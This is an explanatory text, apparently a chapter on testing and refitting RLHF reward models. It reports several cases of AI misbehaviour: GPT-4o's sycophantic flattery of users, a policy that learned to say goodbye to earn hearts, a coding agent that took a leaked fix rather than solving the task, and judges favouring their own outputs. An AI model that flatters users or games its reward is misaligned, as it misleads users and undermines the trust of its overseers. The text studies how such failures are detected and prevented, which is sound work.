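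Voting is less reliable with an untrained judge. *ConsistRM* (2026) found that voting over up to 16 samples from the original Qwen3-4B model gave unstable gains.

### Preference for its own outputs

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between news summaries written by themselves, one another and people. The models judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged each model's confidence across the two. If model X prefers its own summaries to Y's with 60% confidence, and Y prefers its own to X's with 55%, the total is 115%. The total would be 100% if both judges had the same standards, so the excess shows self-preference without any human labels. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models.

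The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own text, though the team notes that the correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

A model may also favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable answers to separate the two explanations. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution on a mathematics problem, that solution was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

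That second figure needs a control, because a model that can't solve a problem may misjudge anyone's wrong answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and subtracted the result. On open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.9 points remained of 37.6%. About half of the effects measured in earlier set-ups were no longer statistically significant. They also found little support for the claim by Chen, Wei and colleagues that longer reasoning reduces the bias.

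A developer should run the test with this control. During policy training, all the responses in a group come from the same policy, so a reward model's general preference for its own model family mostly cancels out. The preference matters more when the reward model compares the policy with a baseline from another family. It could still do harm within a group if some responses resemble the reward model's own writing more than others do.

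### Whether the reasons support the verdict

A pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a critique full of errors can still end with the right verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the correct response for flawed reasons, but very rarely reached correct answers to mathematics problems through invalid reasoning. Training on verdicts alone rewards a flawed critique as much as a sound one if both reach the correct verdict.

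Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured what this does to the reasons. Their model lists criteria, gives a verdict of A, B or tie on each, and then makes a final choice. They compared these judgements with people's written feedback:

| Training | Final choice correct | Criteria match people's | Verdicts on matched criteria correct |
|---|---|---|---|
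| Imitating example evaluations | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then rewarding only the final choice | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Then rewarding the steps as well | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

When the model was rewarded only for its final choice, its choices improved, but its criteria and its verdicts on them got worse. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this decline. The team concludes that the model was learning to fit its reasons to a choice it had already made.

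Its remedy uses a second, frozen model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the final choice. Suppose the reward model picks A and awards all four of its criteria to A, but the second model's verdicts are A, B, tie and A. The two models agree on only two of the four criteria, so the reward model gets half the available reward for that part. Good reference criteria also guide the reward model during training, but it doesn't need them afterwards. The table calls for some caution because the same language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, organised the human feedback and computed the last two columns.

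EnGRICH starts from human critiques, which are expensive to collect. Only 12,000 of its 60,000 training comparisons have them. From these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make, and it continues learning on the comparisons that have only labels. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e points of each kind, the critique's quality is

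q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give q = 6/9, or 0.67. The reward is −1 for an unreadable judgement, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + 0.5q for a right one, here 1.33. A good critique therefore can't compensate for a wrong verdict. In the version built on Gemma3-12B, removing the critique reward raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. The full method's critiques still overlapped only loosely with people's reasons, scoring about 19 out of 100 on a stricter measure.

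Li and colleagues also tested whether better critiques lead to better policies. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy for 100 GRPO updates against each of four frozen reward models, using the tournament:

| Reward model's training | Strict instruction following | General requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Correct verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
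| Verdicts and human reasons, on the 12,000 only | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| Verdicts and similarity to human critiques | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

EnGRICH was best on all three tests and was the only one to improve instruction following, though the gains are small. The comparison suggests that better critiques help, but it includes no scalar reward model, so it can't show whether written judgements work better than plain scores.

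A developer can test an exported model's reasons without either training method. People can check the factual claims in a few hundred critiques against the responses. The developer can then use matched pairs to test whether a stated reason affects the verdict. For example, if a critique gives a wrong date as its only reason for rejecting a response, the developer can correct the date and repeat the judgement. If the response still loses by as much as before, the date was probably not the real reason.

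### Cost and the case for scalar models

A scalar reward model needs one pass through the network per response and generates no text. The hypothetical run described earlier had 1,000 updates with 64 prompts each, which produced 64,000 groups of eight responses. Running a tournament for every group would take at least 896,000 judgements in total. At 300 tokens per judgement, the reward model would write about 270 million tokens, or 540 million if it judged each matched pair in both orders. DeepSeek's team says this inefficiency is an obstacle to using such models in reinforcement learning, although generating samples in parallel adds little delay.

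Writing out a judgement does not always make a reward model more accurate. DeepSeek's team also trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same starting network with compatible data. It was better than the team's generative model at recognising correct answers to checkable questions (66.7% against 59.8%) but worse on a broad benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness (57.9% against 69.0%). Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared policies trained with DPO on different reward models' choices. The average policy score was 48.8 with their 8-billion-parameter generative model, 47.1 with a scalar Skywork model and 46.9 with their 4-billion-parameter generative model.

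Written judgements are most worth the extra compute when the criteria vary from prompt to prompt and someone will read the critiques to look for faults. For routine scoring, a scalar model uses less compute, gives repeatable scores and has no order effects, and developers can calibrate its score gaps directly. A developer can also score every response with the scalar model and send only close or disputed cases to the generative one. If those cases make up 5% of the 64,000 groups, the tournaments need about 13 million tokens instead of 270 million.

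## Deciding when policy updates may begin and when they must stop, from 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

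OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is that the update's sycophancy came from combining several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well in offline tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible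 for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic, and that management approved it because users returned to it more often.

OpenAI now says that behaviour and personality problems can block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. That check comes after training. A developer could have looked for the same fault in the reward before training, but only by testing the sum of all the signals that the policy would train on.

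### Testing the combined reward

In this invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Response A points out the main flaw, and response B praises the plan. The developer is considering adding two rewards to the primary reward. One is based on user ratings, and the other favours a personal tone. The figures already include each reward's weight.

| Reward | A, points out the flaw | B, praises the plan | A's lead |
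|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.00 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| Primary + ratings | 1.10 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Primary + tone | 1.20 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| All three | 1.30 | 1.40 | −0.10 |

Either addition would pass a test by itself, because A still wins. With both, the policy learns to praise the plan.

The weights are also a poor guide to each score's influence unless the developer knows how much each score varies, which can change during training. Once nearly all the policy's responses do well on the primary reward, most of the remaining differences in total reward come from the added scores, even though the weights haven't changed.

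In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different weight on that reward model's score, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

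| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy with the highest weight learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every turn. A developer who looked only at the live test would have chosen that policy.

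The heart model had passed a demanding test beforehand, in which its average scores for ten earlier chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave them. But developers had not optimised any of those models to earn hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to decide on releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

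They also suggest replacing the weighted mix with a constraint, so that the policy can pursue hearts only while its helpfulness score stays high. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) mentions another option, taking the logarithm of each score's sigmoid before adding. Suppose one response scores 3 on helpfulness and −3 on safety, and another scores 0 on both. Their plain sums are equal, but the transformed sums are −3.10 and −1.39, so the balanced response ranks higher. The ranking depends on where zero lies on each scale, so the developer has to centre the scores first. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) multiplies scores for some coding tasks. A solution that fails its tests gets 0 however elegant it is, and one that passes with quality scores of 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.4.

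Whichever rule the developer chooses, it belongs in the exported reward, and the tests of accuracy, shortcuts and overoptimisation should run on its output.

### Conditions fixed in advance

No source supports a universal pass mark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration checks and held-out human judgements but sets no threshold for either. A fixed mark of 70% accuracy would have rejected both reward models Meta used for *Llama 2* (2023). On Meta's own test comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time for helpfulness and the safety model 64.5% of the time for safety. Many of those pairs were nearly tied. Where raters had called one response significantly better, the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%.

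A developer can still set conditions for one particular run. The table is a recommendation, and its thresholds are examples for a general assistant.

| Check on the combined reward | Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parity test | Every undisputed pair comes out in the right order | Block training |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Within 3 points of the agreement between two raters | Block training |
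| Matched pairs for flattery | Flattery gains no more than raters' choices imply | Block training |
| Accuracy in the worst category | The 95% range lies above 50% | Remove those prompts |
| Calibration | Expected calibration error below 0.05 | Rescale and retest |
| Best-of-n sweep | People's preference still rises up to n = 64 | Lower the KL budget |

The fourth condition also affects how many pairs are needed. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 60% only just passes, because the margin of error is 9.6 points.

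Writing the conditions down first matters because bad results are easy to explain away once a team wants to proceed. It also forces the team to decide which failures are serious. If a sound reward model had a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks through bad luck, it would fail at least one 64% of the time, so a team that blocked training on any failure would soon ignore its own rules. A short list of blocking conditions, with one retest on fresh data allowed, is easier to follow. The list should also cover testers' unease. For example, if two testers independently report the same odd behaviour, training could wait until someone has measured it.

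### A pilot run

The last check before the main run is a short run of real policy training. The developer discards the resulting policy.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. The developer first trains a policy without a KL penalty and plots its gold score against its proxy reward to find the proxy reward beyond which the gold score falls. The main run then aims for that proxy reward while keeping the policy close to the reference policy.

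Removing the penalty also makes a pilot more likely to reach the region where the reward fails, because the policy moves further in the same number of updates. A pilot that covers only the first tenth of the planned run, with the planned settings, would probably show only the early rise in quality.

The rest of the procedure is a recommendation. Five or six saved checkpoints each answer the same 400 prompts, including some longer conversations. People who labelled none of the fitting data then compare the answers with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which. An AI judge can cover more prompts, provided it neither supplied labels nor shares a base model with the reward model. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about 5 points, so the pilot can detect a serious decline but not a slight one. The judges should also note anything strange. Lambert warns that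 too much RLHF can make a model feel worse because it becomes verbose, sycophantic or rigid, even without measurable reward hacking.

### When to stop

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating the policy at regular intervals during the main run with a measure other than the reward, stopping after two consecutive falls in that measure, and keeping the best checkpoint.

The test used simulated RLHF training curves. In 60% of them, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through the run and then declined. In the rest, quality kept improving.

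| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the evaluation | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, halfway through | 100% | 64.5% |

Evaluating more often caught the decline sooner. Checks after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned compute, while checks after every 30% saved less than 1%.

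The simulation assumed a clear difference between healthy and declining runs, so real results will probably be less clear. The choice of two falls also depends on the set-up. With checks after every 15% of training and a peak at 65%, a run has hardly any time for four falls before it ends, which is presumably why a four-fall rule almost never stopped one.

Noise is a bigger problem in practice. If quality has levelled off, chance alone will put three consecutive evaluations in falling order one time in six. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but noise can also end a run that is still improving slowly. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise, and a developer can also require the total fall to exceed the margin of error before stopping.

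Two further triggers seem sensible, though neither comes from the simulation. The run should stop at once if a checkpoint fails a blocking test, such as the flattery test. If the average proxy reward passes the highest level at which people have judged responses, the run should pause until they have judged more.

### Screening and audits in a 2026 run

*MiMo-V2.6* describes checks before and during reinforcement learning in unusual detail for a public report. It mainly concerns coding tasks, where the reward comes from running tests, so the faults lie more in the task environments than in a preference score. For instance, an agent asked to fix a bug in the testing library pytest installed a newer release and read the fix from it.

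Before training, Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times. A second agent read the attempts and looked for wrong solutions that had passed and right ones that had failed. For tasks with a known solution, the tests also had to give the same results in eight reruns. A separate "hack agent" then searched the environments for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. The team kept closing the gaps it found and rerunning it until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

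Audits continued during training because a changing policy can find shortcuts that the earlier search missed. When the grading model confirmed that a solution relied on a leaked answer, the system set that solution's reward to zero before comparing it with the rest of its group. Suppose two of four attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.5 and each pass scores 0.5 above it. If one pass turns out to be a hack, its reward becomes zero and the average drops to 0.25. The hack then scores 0.25 below average, so the update makes it less likely. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, not counting any the grader missed.

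A developer can copy the search and the audits for a preference reward more easily than the correction, because whether a warm reply is flattery is often a matter of opinion. When an agent downloads the answer, the developer can prove it from a log.

### After a failed check

The right fix depends on what failed. If the reward model scores a shortcut highly, the developer needs comparisons in which the worse answer uses the shortcut and the better one doesn't, such as a flattering wrong answer against a blunt correct one. The refitted model then needs testing on new prompts, since the old test set has already influenced the training data.

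If the score is unreliable for one kind of request, the developer can remove those prompts and train on the rest. This limits the damage, but the effects of a faulty reward can still spread. In OpenAI's models, for example, mentions of goblins spread beyond the personality whose reward had favoured them. If the reward model works near the reference policy and fails only further away, the developer can lower the KL budget.

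If none of this works in time, the reward model may still be good enough to choose among a few samples. Best-of-4 sampling stays close to the reference policy, and the developer can switch it off at any time.

### Refitting between rounds

A successful training run makes the reward model's earlier test results out of date, because the policy no longer writes the kind of responses the reward model was tested on. *Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new policy's output. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, collected new ones with the latest chat models before each round of tuning, and held out 1,000 examples from every batch for testing.

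When Meta trained its third version only on samples from the second, the model became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested such choices in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled pairs of its answers. They then fitted a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every set-up with eight random seeds.

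In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, refitting prevented that collapse whether the proxy trained on all the comparisons so far, an equal-sized sample from every round, or only the newest ones. Training on all of them worked best. Much of that advantage probably came from having more data, since there were 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round instead of 1,000, and the equal-sized sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

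Restarting each round from the original supervised policy was the most reliable approach. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Averaging the parameters of old and new policies helped, but it couldn't fix the worst runs. A better reward model therefore doesn't necessarily fix a policy that trained too long on a bad one, which is a strong reason to stop early and keep old checkpoints.

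### The case for constant refitting

If refitting works this well, a developer might do it continuously and spend less effort on tests beforehand. The best evidence for this view comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). Their system updates both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 choices. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the system collects a choice between the two on which 100 small scoring networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. This is much more encouraging for using disagreement to select which pairs to label than Gleave and Irving's negative result from 2022.

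*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) offers a smaller example, using a reward fitted to distinguish the policy's responses from human-written ones. The policy exploited response length when the researchers froze this reward, but the shortcut faded when they kept refitting the reward to recent responses.

But frequent refitting did not prevent collapse by itself. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improve for a while and then "tank". They fixed this by changing the policy update to add a small positive constant to every reward signal. However, the same simulator, built on a Gemini reward model, both made the preference choices and judged the final policies. If it had scored flattery highly, the policy would have learned to flatter and the measured win rate would have gone up. OpenAI's A/B test had much the same weakness, and fresh thumbs-up data would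 have reinforced the model's flattery.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, identify a problem with refitting on fresh output alone. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and appears in a box, and one component of the reward checks for the box. The developer measures how often a successful answer gets a higher score than a failed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect box-checker always wins against an unboxed failure and ties with a boxed wrong answer, so its result is

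1 − q/2,

where q is the share of failures that have a box. In their experiment, training taught the policy to use boxes and raised q from 0.16 to 0.96. A perfect checker's result would therefore fall from 0.92 to 0.52, although nothing is wrong with it.

If a developer responds by refitting the checker on the latest responses, the checker has almost no unboxed answers to learn from. On an electrocardiogram benchmark, this kind of refitting made a component worse at catching failures outside the current policy's output and led to more broken constraints. Keeping examples of the old failures in the data prevented the damage. The misleading measurement arises only when developers judge a component by overall success, but failures are still scarce when the component's labels are correct. A safety score refitted only on a well-behaved policy's responses would also have too few failures to learn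 from.

Fixed tests take little extra computation even at this pace. Asghari's online method scores about 2,000 new responses per update, so scoring 1,000 stored pairs with the reward model after every tenth update would add roughly 10% to the scoring. Those pairs should include the failures that the policy no longer produces.
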